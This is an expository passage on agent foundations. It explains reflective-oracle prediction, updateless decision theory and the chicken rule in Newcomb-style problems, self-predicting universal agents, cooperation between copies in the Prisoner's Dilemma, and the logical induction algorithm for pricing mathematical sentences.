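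The leaky machine from the earlier example runs forever with probability 0.2. With a reflective oracle, its completion competes with the other hypotheses on equal terms. In the new mixture, its weight after ten bits has fallen by a further factor of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, relative to a similar machine that always halts. But the new mixture requires each machine to calculate a limit on its queries before each bit, without using the oracle, and all agents that share the oracle must have the same prior. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that completion does not harm the convergence results or the loss bounds for environments that always halt, so the gain is mainly conceptual.

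One reflective-oracle researcher has placed this predictor halfway between reflective-oracle induction and logical induction. It resembles a logical inductor in that the oracle's answers concern one reasoner's own probabilities, and a logical inductor also has beliefs about its own prices. But no program can compute the mixture, because it dominates every program, and it predicts the bits of a sequence rather than the truth of sentences.

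### Predicting bits and believing theorems

A sequence can consist of mathematical facts, such as the parities of pi's digits. Some short program computes all of these bits, so the predictor soon becomes nearly certain of most of them. The length of the calculation makes no difference, so we can't use this predictor to explain why the ticket on the googolth digit would be priced at 50 cents.

Now suppose the sequence gives the truth values of sentences of arithmetic, with each sentence followed by its negation. No machine with a limit-computable reflective oracle can compute all of this sequence. But every even bit is the opposite of the one before it, and the predictor learns this rule with bounded total error, just as it learned to copy. It learns the rule from examples, though, and might at first give a high probability to a sentence and its negation both being true. Someone also has to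 reveal the truth of each sentence before the predictor forecasts the next. The theorems don't cover what to believe about the twin prime claim before it is settled, or how a proof of one conjecture should affect belief in another.

Fallenstein and colleagues saw their predictor as a step towards a theory of very intelligent systems that reason about one another. They noted that reflective oracles do not exist in the real world, so real systems will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict other predictors.

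## How should an agent decide when its own choice is a mathematical fact?

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is a standard test for decision theories. One box contains $1,000, and a second contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take both boxes or only the second. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the second box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. Taking both boxes adds $1,000 to whatever is in the second, yet agents who take only the second end up far richer.

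If the agent is a program, the predictor can run it. The agent's choice is then the output of a calculation, just as the googolth digit of pi is. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009, and it has since grown into a family of theories. A UDT agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its own algorithm wherever that algorithm runs, including inside the predictor. To do this, it has to compare what would happen under each output. But its program has only one output, so all the other cases it considers are mathematically impossible.

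### True conditionals that are worthless

In ordinary logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if an agent A in fact takes both boxes, the sentence "if A takes one box, Santa Claus appears" is true. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Vladimir Slepnev, 2011) uses this example. If A is an ordinary program that halts, Peano arithmetic proves what A outputs, and therefore also proves the sentence about Santa Claus, which is called a spurious conditional.

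Finding a proof of a spurious conditional can also make the conditional true. Suppose A can take either $5 or $10. It searches the proofs from PA until it finds a payoff for each action, then takes the better one. Suppose it first finds proofs of "if A takes the $5, it gets $5" and "if A takes the $10, it gets nothing". A then takes the $5. The second conditional is true because A does not take the $10, so PA has proved nothing false and A has made no logical error. Whether this happens depends on the order in which A searches the proofs.

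Earlier versions of this kind of agent stopped searching at a fixed proof length, but the decision problem doesn't determine what that length should be. A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested that a conditional is spurious if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its "if" part or to prove its "then" part. Slepnev replied that one could defeat this test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

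Another suggestion was to assume that each run of the agent has a small chance of acting at random, so that no action is impossible. In Newcomb's problem, A runs once for the prediction and once for the choice. Suppose A normally takes both boxes and the two runs randomise separately. If A takes only one box, then probably the choice run acted at random and the prediction run did not, so the box is empty. Taking one box therefore looks nearly worthless, and A goes on taking both. The method works if the two runs always randomise together, but Slepnev thought this too strong an assumption, especially for games between separate copies of an agent.

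### The halting-oracle model

Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov found a way to keep spurious conditionals out of PA's reach. Their world is a program U that does the following, where output 1 means taking only the second box and output 2 means taking both:

1. Put $1,000 in the first box.
2. Run A. If it outputs 1, put $1,000,000 in the second box. Otherwise leave that box empty.
3. Run A again. If it outputs 1, pay out the second box. Otherwise pay out both.

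A has the source code of U and of itself. It also has a halting oracle, which it uses only to find out what PA proves:

1. For each action a, check whether PA proves "A does not output a". If it does for some a, output that action at once.
2. For each action a, find a payoff u such that PA proves "if A outputs a, then U pays u". If there is no such payoff for some action, give up.
3. Output the action with the highest payoff.

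Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe", and it is now known as the chicken rule. PA can express statements about A even though A consults an oracle, because an arithmetic formula can describe the output of such a program.

The first lemma is that PA proves two conditionals: if A outputs 1, U pays $1,000,000, and if A outputs 2, U pays $1,000. Both follow from substituting A's output into U's code. With 1, U fills the second box and pays out its contents, and with 2, U leaves the second box empty and pays out $1,000. Neither proof uses A's code.

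The second lemma is that if PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, then it proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose PA also proved that if A outputs 1, U pays $42. Combined with the first lemma, this would imply that if A outputs 1, then 42 = 1,000,000, so PA would prove that A does not output 1. But then the chicken rule would make A output 1, and PA would have proved something false. The same argument works for output 2. If PA proved that A outputs neither, A would output whichever action it checks first, and PA would again have proved something false.

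So A gets past the first step, finds exactly one payoff for each action, and takes only the second box. It receives $1,000,000.

The proof needs the theory to be sound, not just consistent. Slepnev originally wrote in the post that a spurious proof would make the theory inconsistent, but a reader corrected this. For example, suppose A uses the consistent but false theory "PA, and PA is inconsistent", and checks output 1 first. This theory proves its own inconsistency, and an inconsistent theory proves everything, so it proves that it proves "A does not output 1". It therefore proves that the chicken rule makes A output 1, and hence that A does not output 2. But because the theory is consistent, it does not prove "A does not output 1". A therefore moves on to output 2, finds the proof that it does not output 2, and outputs 2. It takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

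If PA is sound, A never carries out the threat in its first step. The threat works by preventing PA from proving what A will do. If PA proved that A outputs 1, it would also prove that A does not output 2, and A would then output 2. We can prove that A takes one box only because we assume that PA is sound, which PA cannot prove about itself.

This gives a clear sense in which A's decision is the best one, even though A is a deterministic part of a deterministic world. If PA proves the utility of each action, A takes the action with the highest utility. We also don't have to tell A where its copies are. If we rewrite U so that the calls to A are hard to recognise, A does just as well as long as PA can prove that the new program is equivalent to the old one.

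### When PA cannot prove what an action pays

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. If the players have the same program and the same payoffs, PA proves that their outputs match. The agent in Slepnev's model then compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and cooperates.

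If the other player has a different program, PA may prove nothing about what that player does when A cooperates. A then cannot prove a payoff for cooperating, so it gives up at its second step. In the discussion of the post, participants rated games between different programs as moderately difficult and said they did not know how to begin on games with different payoffs. One commenter proposed assigning a payoff of 0 to any action whose payoff A cannot prove. Slepnev agreed that such an agent would run, but was uncomfortable calling its choice optimal.

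An agent can also run into difficulty when it can prove more than the predictor can. Suppose A can work out the prediction before choosing. If the second box is full, A can prove that taking both pays $1,001,000. If it is empty, A can prove that taking both pays $1,000 and taking one pays nothing. A takes both boxes in either case. The predictor doesn't need to be very powerful to prove this, so it leaves the second box empty. A less powerful agent, which can prove that the prediction will match its choice but not what the prediction is, gets the million.

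An ordinary program can work out what many of these agents do, without any oracle. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) explains how, using provability logic, in which □φ stands for "PA proves φ". Suppose U pays $10 if A outputs 1 and $5 otherwise, and A outputs 1 exactly when PA proves "if A outputs 1, then U pays $10". Let p be "A outputs 1". PA proves that U pays $10 exactly when p holds, so

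p if and only if □(p → p).

PA proves p → p, which is true by logic alone, so p is true and A gets $10. Newcomb's problem has the same form, with payoffs of $1,000,000 and $1,000.

More complicated agents and worlds give longer formulas, but the agent's output always depends on what PA proves about that output, so every mention of the output in the agent's formula is inside a □. A theorem of provability logic guarantees that such equations have a solution with no self-reference, and a program can find the solution and check whether it is true. This works as long as there are finitely many actions and payoffs and we can translate the world into the same logic.

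The agent in this example has no chicken rule, and PA proves what the agent will do. The agent is safe from spurious conditionals because it looks for the best payoff first. If PA proves "if A outputs 1, then U pays $10", A outputs 1. This makes the "if" part true, and since PA is sound, A receives the $10. Spurious conditionals are harmful only when they make an agent reject an action, because the agent then never takes the action and so never tests the conditional.

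### Fixing the oracle's answer

Reflective oracles offer another way to represent a predictor, since one machine can query the oracle about another. The causal agents in *Reflective Oracles* do badly on Newcomb's problem. They hold the prediction fixed while they vary their own action, so they always calculate that taking both boxes gains them $1,000. For the same reason, they defect against their own copies.

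In February 2015, Taylor proposed an agent that varies the oracle's answer instead. As before, the agent takes the action that the oracle returns for a machine E at threshold 1/2, but E now runs the whole world twice. Each run uses a masked oracle, a copy of the real oracle with one answer altered. The masked oracle always answers the agent's own query, (E, 1/2), with 1 in the first run and 0 in the second. E outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2 exactly when the first run has the higher expected payoff.

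For Newcomb's problem, let 1 now mean taking both boxes and 0 taking only the second. Let x be the agent's action and y the prediction. Both are answers to the query (E, 1/2), and the agent receives

1,000x + 1,000,000(1 − y).

Masking the oracle changes x and y together. The agent gets $1,000 if the answer is fixed at 1 and $1,000,000 if it is fixed at 0. If we divide payoffs by the largest possible one, $1,001,000, E outputs 1 with probability about 0.001. The real oracle must therefore answer 0, and the agent takes one box.

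Taylor's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma gives the agent a payoff of x − 10y, where x is the agent's move, y is the other player's move, and 1 means defecting. If the other player is a copy, its move is also an answer to (E, 1/2). Fixing the answer at 1 gives a payoff of 1 − 10 = −9, and fixing it at 0 gives 0, so both copies cooperate.

Suppose the predictor queries the oracle about the agent's whole program instead of E. The agent's program only passes on the oracle's answer about E, so the two queries should have the same answer. But the mask changes only the answer about E, so the prediction is the real oracle's answer in both of E's runs, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. The agent therefore takes both boxes. The real oracle has to predict this, so the second box is empty and the agent gets $1,000. The agent also defects against a player whose program differs slightly from its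 own but always gives the same output.

This happens because a masked oracle need not be reflective. If the oracle really answered 1 about E every time, the agent's program would always output 1, and a reflective oracle would have to answer 1 about that program too. The mask changes one answer but not the others that depend on it. Slepnev's agent does not have this problem, since PA can prove the equivalences in a chain of programs of any length.

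One possible repair is to replace the masked oracle with a reflective oracle that gives the chosen answer and otherwise stays close to the real one, but such an oracle may not exist. For example, if a machine always outputs 1, no reflective oracle can answer 0 about it at threshold 1/2. Taylor wondered whether one could build E so that both answers are always possible, comparing this to the chicken rule's effect on proofs, but didn't have a construction.

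### Conditioning on the choice

A commenter on Taylor's post favoured a different approach, which was to treat "A outputs 1" as an uncertain mathematical statement and condition on it. The agent would work out its expected payoff from

P(U pays u | A outputs a) = P(U pays u and A outputs a) / P(A outputs a)

and take the action with the highest expectation.

In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, conditioning on the agent's output works with any coherent probabilities over PA that assign both outputs nonzero probability. PA proves that if A outputs 1, the payoff is $1,000,000, and if A outputs 2, the payoff is $1,000. Both conditionals hold in every complete extension of PA, so conditioning on output 1 makes the $1,000,000 certain. Spurious conditionals have no effect because an agent that conditions on output 1 considers only the extensions in which A outputs 1.

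The decision is harder when PA cannot prove how the payoff depends on the action. Suppose the predictor runs a different program B, which always gives the same output as A, but PA cannot rule out any of the four combinations of outputs. An agent that builds a complete extension of PA by tossing coins, with the sentences about these outputs first on its list, treats the outputs as independent. It therefore assigns probability 1/2 to the second box being full, whatever A does. It expects $500,000 from taking one box and $501,000 from taking both, so it takes both.

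Another agent might have seen A and B agree on many other problems and give a probability of 0.99 to their agreeing on this one. One box is then worth $990,000 and two are worth $11,000, so this agent takes one. Both agents follow the same decision rule and can have coherent probabilities. They differ only in how they handle logical uncertainty. The commenter made the general point that it is hard to settle whether conditioning is an acceptable way to consider alternatives, because the answer seems to depend on the algorithm that supplies the probabilities. The commenter thought most people were not very optimistic about conditioning, but still considered it the leading contender.

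If P(A outputs a) is 0, the formula divides by zero. For an agent that is an ordinary halting program and has coherent probabilities, this happens for every action it doesn't take, because PA proves which action it takes. An agent with a halting oracle can avoid this by combining the chicken rule with the coin-tossing construction. The chicken rule prevents PA from refuting either output, so the coin-tossing construction gives both a positive probability. A low reflective oracle does not guarantee this.

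### Agents that predict their own actions

Agents can also learn about their own choices from experience, without proving anything about their programs. Hutter's AIXI predicts only its percepts (observations and rewards). It treats its actions as inputs from outside the world, like a video game player's inputs to the game. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a version that applies Solomonoff induction to a single sequence of actions and percepts and conditions on each action it considers.

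Without a reflective oracle, this agent's choices are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so it has no correct hypothesis about itself. Wyeth and Hutter show that this can spoil its predictions even in a simple environment where the reward equals the last action, 0 or 1. The percepts then copy the actions, and Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this kind of rule. The proof relies on an adversary to choose the actions, though, and nobody knows whether the agent would choose such actions itself.

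A reflective oracle puts the agent back into its own hypothesis class. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, describes an agent that uses the oracle-based version of Solomonoff induction to predict actions and percepts together. At each step it does the following:

1. For each available action, condition on the history so far and on taking that action.
2. Predict everything that follows, including its own later actions, and work out the expected total reward.
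3. Take the action with the highest total.

A machine with the oracle can carry out these steps, so if the rest of the world is also such a machine, the agent's predictions converge to the truth along the path it actually follows.

Wyeth's agent predicts its later actions instead of planning them, because it might not control them. In one example, a robot cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Wyeth's agent can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out.

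But an agent that doesn't assume it will follow its plans can be too timid. Suppose it wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. If the agent assigns too much probability to sinking, it never jumps in, so it never finds out that it would have swum. Wyeth hoped to prove that an agent that is confident enough in its own future choices is nearly optimal, but later marked the theorem as broken. The proof fails because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take.

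Meulemans and colleagues prove that a trap like this can be permanent for agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on self-prediction after that. For some computable environment and some choice of the programming language that determines which hypotheses count as simple, such an agent never comes to act optimally by its own beliefs, even though its hypothesis class contains the truth. No oracle prevents this, but agents that plan further and further ahead over time avoid it.

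Wyeth's agent never divides by zero, because its predictor gives every finite history a positive probability. But a very small probability may be almost as troublesome. If the agent could read its own source code, it would presumably become nearly certain of its next action. Its prediction for any other action would then come from whatever unlikely hypotheses remained, such as one in which radiation had corrupted its memory. In effect, the agent would judge an alternative by what happens when it malfunctions. Wyeth lists the agent's behaviour in this situation as an open problem.

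### Cooperating with a possible copy

Meulemans and colleagues also condition on the agent's own action and apply this to games. Each of their hypotheses is a universe, a program that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. When the agent considers an action, it gives more weight to universes in which it would take that action. If another player in those universes has a similar program, the agent's action is evidence about what that player will do. This is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would most like to learn it had taken.

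Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated forever between players who care only about the current round. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player initially assigns probability α to the other being its exact copy, and the remaining probability to the other's program being an independent draw from the same distribution as its own.

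Suppose both players have defected in every round so far, and let m be the probability that a program drawn from this distribution would have done so. If the players are copies, a single draw explains both records, which has probability m. If they are independent, it takes two draws, with probability m². The probability that the other player is a copy is therefore

αm / (αm + (1 − α)m²) = α / (α + (1 − α)m).

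Cooperating pays 1 more than defecting against a copy, and 1 less against an independent player. So the agent cooperates when the probability of a copy is above 1/2, which means

α > m/(1 + m).

In the first round m is 1, so the agent cooperates immediately only if α is above 1/2. If α is 0.2, it cooperates only once m falls below 0.25. If 40 per cent of programs defect in the first round and 24 per cent in both of the first two, the players defect twice and then cooperate forever. They switch to cooperating because mutual defection is evidence that they are the same. But if α is 0.1 and 20 per cent of programs always defect against a defector, the threshold for α never falls below 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17, so the players defect forever.

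The outcome depends on the value of α the players start with. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses makes α large, since a universe with two copies of a program takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different programs. They also prove that Solomonoff's prior always makes an agent's program and its environment statistically dependent, and that this dependence can be arbitrarily strong for some pairs. Neither point shows that α is above the threshold in a particular game. A copy of a 100-bit program has about 2^100 times the weight of any one other program of that length, but there can be up to 2^100 others, so their combined weight may be similar to the copy's.

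Wyeth thinks it matters less whether an agent predicts its actions and percepts jointly or separately. With a reflective oracle, both methods give every history the same probability up to a constant factor, so the choice is little more than a difference in initial bias. Meulemans and colleagues similarly find that an agent with separate beliefs about its environment can also learn to cooperate, by believing that the environment copies its moves. The threshold for α is the same, but the belief is false, because the other player chooses independently in each round. The initial bias still matters a great deal here, since α determines whether the players ever cooperate. Wyeth has not yet studied how the self-predicting agent plays against copies of itself, and expects that it would need a specially chosen "cooperative" reflective oracle.

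Once two copies have settled on cooperation, the probability of defecting approaches 0, and conditioning on defection again becomes a problem. Meulemans and colleagues use a limit to define what a copy should predict about the other if it defects. They take a series of beliefs in which both copies cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε, and let ε shrink to 0. For every ε above 0, if one copy defects, so does the other. The prediction stays the same in the limit, so cooperation is the best choice.

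But other series have the same limit. If the remaining probability ε goes to the case where only the first player defects, that player predicts that the other would still cooperate, so defecting looks better. The players actually behave the same way in both series, so we can't use their behaviour to choose between them. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when players must also learn their own payoffs, any set of deterministic strategies is an equilibrium in their sense for some choice of beliefs. This is because each player can believe that any deviation would be a disaster, like the two players stuck in their routines in repeated Matching Pennies. Thompson sampling might help here too, but nobody has yet adapted it to agents that treat their own actions as evidence.

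## How does logical induction assign probabilities without an oracle?

In the example with programs A and B, two agents followed the same decision rule but chose differently because they handled logical uncertainty differently. Garrabrant and colleagues set a standard for handling it well that an ordinary program can meet. The betting argument for coherence forbids any sure loss, so it rules out a price of 50 cents for the ticket on the googolth digit of pi. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no bookmaker with limited computing time can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount.

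### Theorems, prices and traders

A deductive process is a program that publishes a growing list of theorems, day by day. In the standard example, the list for day n, Dₙ, contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner tries to judge sentences before they appear on the list.

Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence, and has to buy or sell any number of shares at that price. A share of a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means the reasoner assigns φ a probability of 0.7. A market is a sequence of daily prices that some program can compute.

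A trader is a program that takes the number n and writes a formula for its orders on day n. The formula uses the prices through day n to determine how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. The trader is efficient if the time it takes to write the formula grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³. The formula must be continuous, so that a tiny change in prices changes the orders only slightly.

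If traders' strategies didn't have to be continuous, there might be no stable prices. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". A share of χ is worth $1 if today's price is below 50 cents, and nothing otherwise. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or more would make money at every possible price. A continuous trader can't switch from buying to selling without passing through a price at which it does neither.

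To judge whether a trader is winning, we have to value shares in sentences that nobody has settled yet. A world is plausible on day n if it marks every sentence true or false, obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and makes everything in Dₙ true. Such a world may still contradict PA in a way that the theorems published so far don't rule out. A trader's net worth in a world is its cash plus the value of its shares there.

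A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A market that meets the criterion is a logical inductor.

Suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, and the deductive process publishes the sentence on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day is down $4.50 on day 9 in the worst plausible world. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1 in all plausible worlds, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever and exploits the market.

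Traders can also profit from sentences that PA never settles. If "PA is consistent" costs 20 cents and its negation 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth $10.

### The algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces a logical inductor for any deductive process:

1. List the traders. Go through all pairs of a program and a polynomial, and give each program only as many steps as its polynomial allows. If it hasn't written a valid formula by then, it makes no trades that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list.
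2. Cap their losses. For each trader and each whole number b, make a version with a budget of $b. This version scales down its orders whenever they could cost it more than its budget in some plausible world.
3. Combine all the versions into one large trader, the trading firm. The k-th trader's version with budget b has a weight of 2^(−k−b), and the k-th trader joins on day k.
4. On day n, find prices at which the firm's orders gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. Sentences that the firm doesn't trade have a price of 0.

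Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the prices in step 4 exist. According to the theorem, every continuous map from a finite-dimensional cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. Here, the map raises each sentence's price by the number of shares the firm would buy, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, but keeps every price between $0 and $1. At a fixed point, any sentence the firm buys already costs $1 and any sentence it sells costs $0, so the firm can't gain in any world.

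For example, suppose the firm trades only one sentence, and at price p it buys 2(0.6 − p) shares, where a negative number means selling. The fixed point is 60 cents, where the firm buys nothing. If it bought a tenth of a share at every price, the fixed point would be $1.

The algorithm needs only an approximation to the fixed point. It tries lists of fractions until it finds prices that are close enough. It can check each list because only finitely many sentences matter that day, so it needs no oracle. By contrast, the fixed points used for reflective probabilities and reflective oracles have to be right about infinitely many sentences or machines at once.

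The firm can never gain more than $1 in total, because its daily gains are at most $1/2, $1/4, $1/8 and so on. If some efficient trader exploited these prices, one of its budgeted versions would too, and the firm would receive a fixed fraction of that version's unlimited gains. With these weights, all the other versions together can lose at most $2, so the firm's gains would also be unlimited. This contradicts the $1 limit, so no efficient trader exploits the prices.

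### Learning the odds on a digit of pi

Let φₙ be the sentence "the 10ⁿth digit of pi is odd", so φ₁₀₀ is the claim on the ticket. Writing φₙ down takes little time, but known methods need at least about 10ⁿ steps to find the digit. We assume these digits look random to efficient traders. This means if a trader selects infinitely many of the sentences, using an efficient rule that may depend continuously on the prices, half of the selected sentences are true in the long run.

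Suppose the price of φₙ on day n is below 40 cents on infinitely many days. A trader can profit from this in the following way:

1. On day n, buy one share of φₙ if its price is 40 cents or less, none if it is 45 cents or more, and a fraction of a share in between.
2. Never hold more than one unsettled share in total. Before buying, spend a limited time checking which earlier sentences the deductive process has settled, and reduce the order if necessary.

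About half of the trader's shares will pay $1, because our assumption covers the way it selects them. It pays at most 45 cents a share, so it gains at least 5 cents a share on average, or about $500 after 10,000 shares. The second rule limits what it can lose on unsettled shares. The trader therefore exploits the market.

A logical inductor can't allow this, so the price of φₙ on day n falls below 40 cents on only finitely many days. The same argument works for any price below 50 cents, and a trader that sells shares rules out overpricing. So as n grows, the price of φₙ on day n approaches 50 cents, long before the deductive process determines the digit. Once it does, the price of φₙ moves towards $0 or $1. The same reasoning gives a price of 10 cents for the claim that the digit is a 7.

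But the trader may need an enormous amount of time. Suppose the shortest proof about a digit has about as many characters as the digit's position in pi. If the trader buys a share on day 10, it has to wait until about day 10^10 for the result. Its next purchase is about digit number 10^(10^10), and it can't buy a third share until about that day. Garrabrant and colleagues chose their traders to make the proofs simple, and a cleverer trader could make money sooner.

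### What every logical inductor learns

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, explains why a single criterion has so many consequences. If an efficient method can find a pattern in mathematics that the prices don't reflect, some trader can use it to make money. A logical inductor's prices must therefore come to reflect the pattern.

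The price of each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could profit from the endless swings by buying low and selling high. The limiting prices are coherent probabilities. If the limiting prices of two mutually exclusive sentences φ and ψ didn't add up to the limiting price of "φ or ψ", a trader could profit by buying the cheaper side and selling the more expensive one every day.

A logical inductor also learns many patterns before it could verify them. If an efficient program lists theorems φ₁, φ₂, ..., the price of φₙ on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though PA can't prove this for all inputs at once. PA can still prove it for each individual input, because the proof only has to trace the program's run on that input. The price on day n of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" therefore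 approaches $1, even if the run would finish long after day n. The combined price of the three possible outputs also approaches $1, although the correct one may still be unknown.

In the comments on Yuan's post, Corfield argued that mathematicians' degrees of belief depend heavily on analogies between areas. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, replied that a logical inductor picks up any analogy an efficient trader could use. For instance, if two lists of hard sentences are usually true or false together, their prices come to match, except where other evidence separates them. Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies take the form of two lists matched item by item. Benson-Tilsen agreed, but added that if mathematicians have some procedure for guessing accurately, an efficient trader could presumably use it too.

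The guarantees on calibration are weaker. Suppose sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and each group has its own unpredictable digit. The sentences in a group are all true if its digit is even, and all false otherwise. A price of 50 cents is reasonable for each sentence. But if the tenth group is true, at least 90 per cent of the sentences so far are true. In cases like this, the average error can keep drifting away from zero, unlike that of Kusum's predictor. The average error does converge to zero if the frequency of true sentences approaches a limit, or if an efficient program can work out each result before the next price is due.

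A sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes has a limiting price strictly between $0 and $1. If the price went to zero, a trader starting with $1 could exploit the market by buying one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. It would buy infinitely many shares without ever spending more than $1, and there would always be a plausible world in which every share is worth $1, because PA never refutes the sentence.

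Simpler sentences have probabilities that stay further from 0 and 1. If the shortest description of an open sentence has K bits, its limiting probability is at least a constant times 2^(−K). Any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list also has a limiting probability above 0, as Demski required. We can therefore condition on such a theory, which gives a logical inductor for PA plus the new axioms.

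### Programs that halt and programs that don't

No program can decide the halting problem, but a logical inductor predicts halting well for many groups of programs. If an efficient method lists programs that all halt, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to "the n-th program halts" approaches 1 as n grows, even if the programs take extremely long to run. If the method instead lists programs that PA proves run forever, that probability approaches 0.

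The remaining programs run forever, but PA can't prove that they do. For each of them, the limiting probability of "this program halts" stays above zero, because the sentence is independent of PA. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, and any efficiently generated list of programs that never halt, the probability assigned on day n to "the n-th program halts within f(n) steps" approaches zero as n grows. This holds even if the list repeats a single program forever.

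A logical inductor thus ends up like the earlier agent that gave a program a positive probability of halting but zero probability of halting within any particular number of steps. The inductor violates Gaifman's condition, as any computable method with coherent limiting beliefs must.

The same results apply to searches for contradictions. The price of "no proof of 0 = 1 from PA has f(n) or fewer characters" approaches $1, but the limiting price of "PA is consistent" stays below $1. If ZFC is consistent, a logical inductor built on PA also assigns prices approaching $1 to the corresponding statements about proofs from ZFC. It can also assign high probability to a theory's inconsistency before anyone finds a contradiction. If an efficient method lists inconsistent theories, the price on day n of "the n-th theory is inconsistent" approaches $1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions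 are very long.

### Beliefs about its own prices

A logical inductor is an ordinary program, so PA can express statements about its prices. Suppose an efficient method lists sentences together with ranges for their prices on day n. Consider the statement that the n-th sentence's price is inside its range. The price of this statement approaches $1 when the sentence's price is inside the range by some small margin, and $0 when it is outside by that margin. The margins can shrink to zero as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this approximate version of the reflection principle for an algorithm that we can write down.

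As with the reflection principle, self-referring sentences don't lead to contradictions. One example is the sequence of sentences "my price on day n is below 80 cents", one for each n. As n grows, the nth sentence's price on day n approaches 80 cents, and gets so close that no efficient trader can reliably predict which side of 80 cents it will be on.

A logical inductor's price for a sentence on day n also comes to match its expected price for a later day, such as day 2n or day 2ⁿ. Conditional on that later price being above 95 cents, the sentence's probability today is about 0.95 or more, even if the sentence now seems unlikely. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out this kind of trust in future prices, because the trust is probabilistic and doesn't require a proof.

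The theorem makes a sensible exception for paradoxes. Suppose a sentence states that the probability a logical inductor assigns it tomorrow will be below 50%. If we condition on that probability being exactly 50%, the sentence is false, and the inductor learns to give it a probability near zero. The inductor gives it a probability of about 50% if we condition only on tomorrow's probability being very close to 50%.

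### Compared with the oracle models

The limiting prices are coherent and are 0 only for sentences that PA refutes, like the probabilities that an agent with a halting oracle can produce by tossing coins. Such an agent can also calculate the limiting prices, since they are limit-computable. A program without an oracle can compute the price of any sentence on any day, but anyone who could estimate the limiting prices to any desired accuracy could solve the halting problem, by the same argument as for the coin-tossing probabilities.

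A program can also approximate Demski's prior, and its probabilities are coherent in the limit too. The advantage of logical induction is in its prices before the limit. The program that approximated the coin-tossing probabilities could give a digit's ten possible values very uneven probabilities until it had time to compute the digit. If a logical inductor did this on a long enough list of digits, traders would exploit it.

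A logical inductor can predict other agents from their programs alone, without sharing an oracle with them, but its predictions become accurate only in the long run. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists well-calibrated predictions about other programs, including other logical inductors, among a logical inductor's capabilities. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests using such predictions in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate either finds one in the time available or doesn't. The probability that a logical inductor assigns to "my opponent cooperates" would give the agent a degree of confidence before the search ends.

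### No guarantee on any given day

If someone sets every price to zero on day 23, the market is still a logical inductor, because traders can gain only a finite amount from one day's mistakes. The criterion therefore doesn't require any particular price for φ₁₀₀ on day 100. The criterion supports pricing late digits of pi at 50 cents as a general policy, but it doesn't support that price for the ticket on the googolth digit today.

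No program can calculate how long to wait for a theorem's price to settle near $1. Suppose a program could compute, for each theorem and each margin, a day after which the theorem's price always stays within that margin of $1. To find out whether PA proves φ, we could search for a proof while checking whether φ's price is ever outside a margin after the day computed for that margin. If φ isn't a theorem, its limiting price is below $1, so this eventually happens. We could then decide what PA proves, which is impossible.

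This problem affects any computable method whose limiting probabilities are coherent and reach 1 only for theorems, not just logical induction. Useful bounds may still be possible for narrower groups of sentences. *ARCHES* notes that the theory gives no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for particular tasks, and suggests developing them in future work.

### Running time and the list of traders

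Garrabrant and colleagues say that the algorithm is not for practical use. If the trading firm trades 100 sentences, the algorithm may have to check about 10³⁰ combinations of truth values for each list of prices, and there are more than 10²⁰⁰ possible lists even if prices are limited to whole cents. They compare the algorithm to Solomonoff induction, which no program can compute, but whose idea of weighing many predictors by accuracy and simplicity is common in practical statistics. They thought experiments would be needed to show whether a smaller set of fast traders and approximate prices would work well in a limited field.

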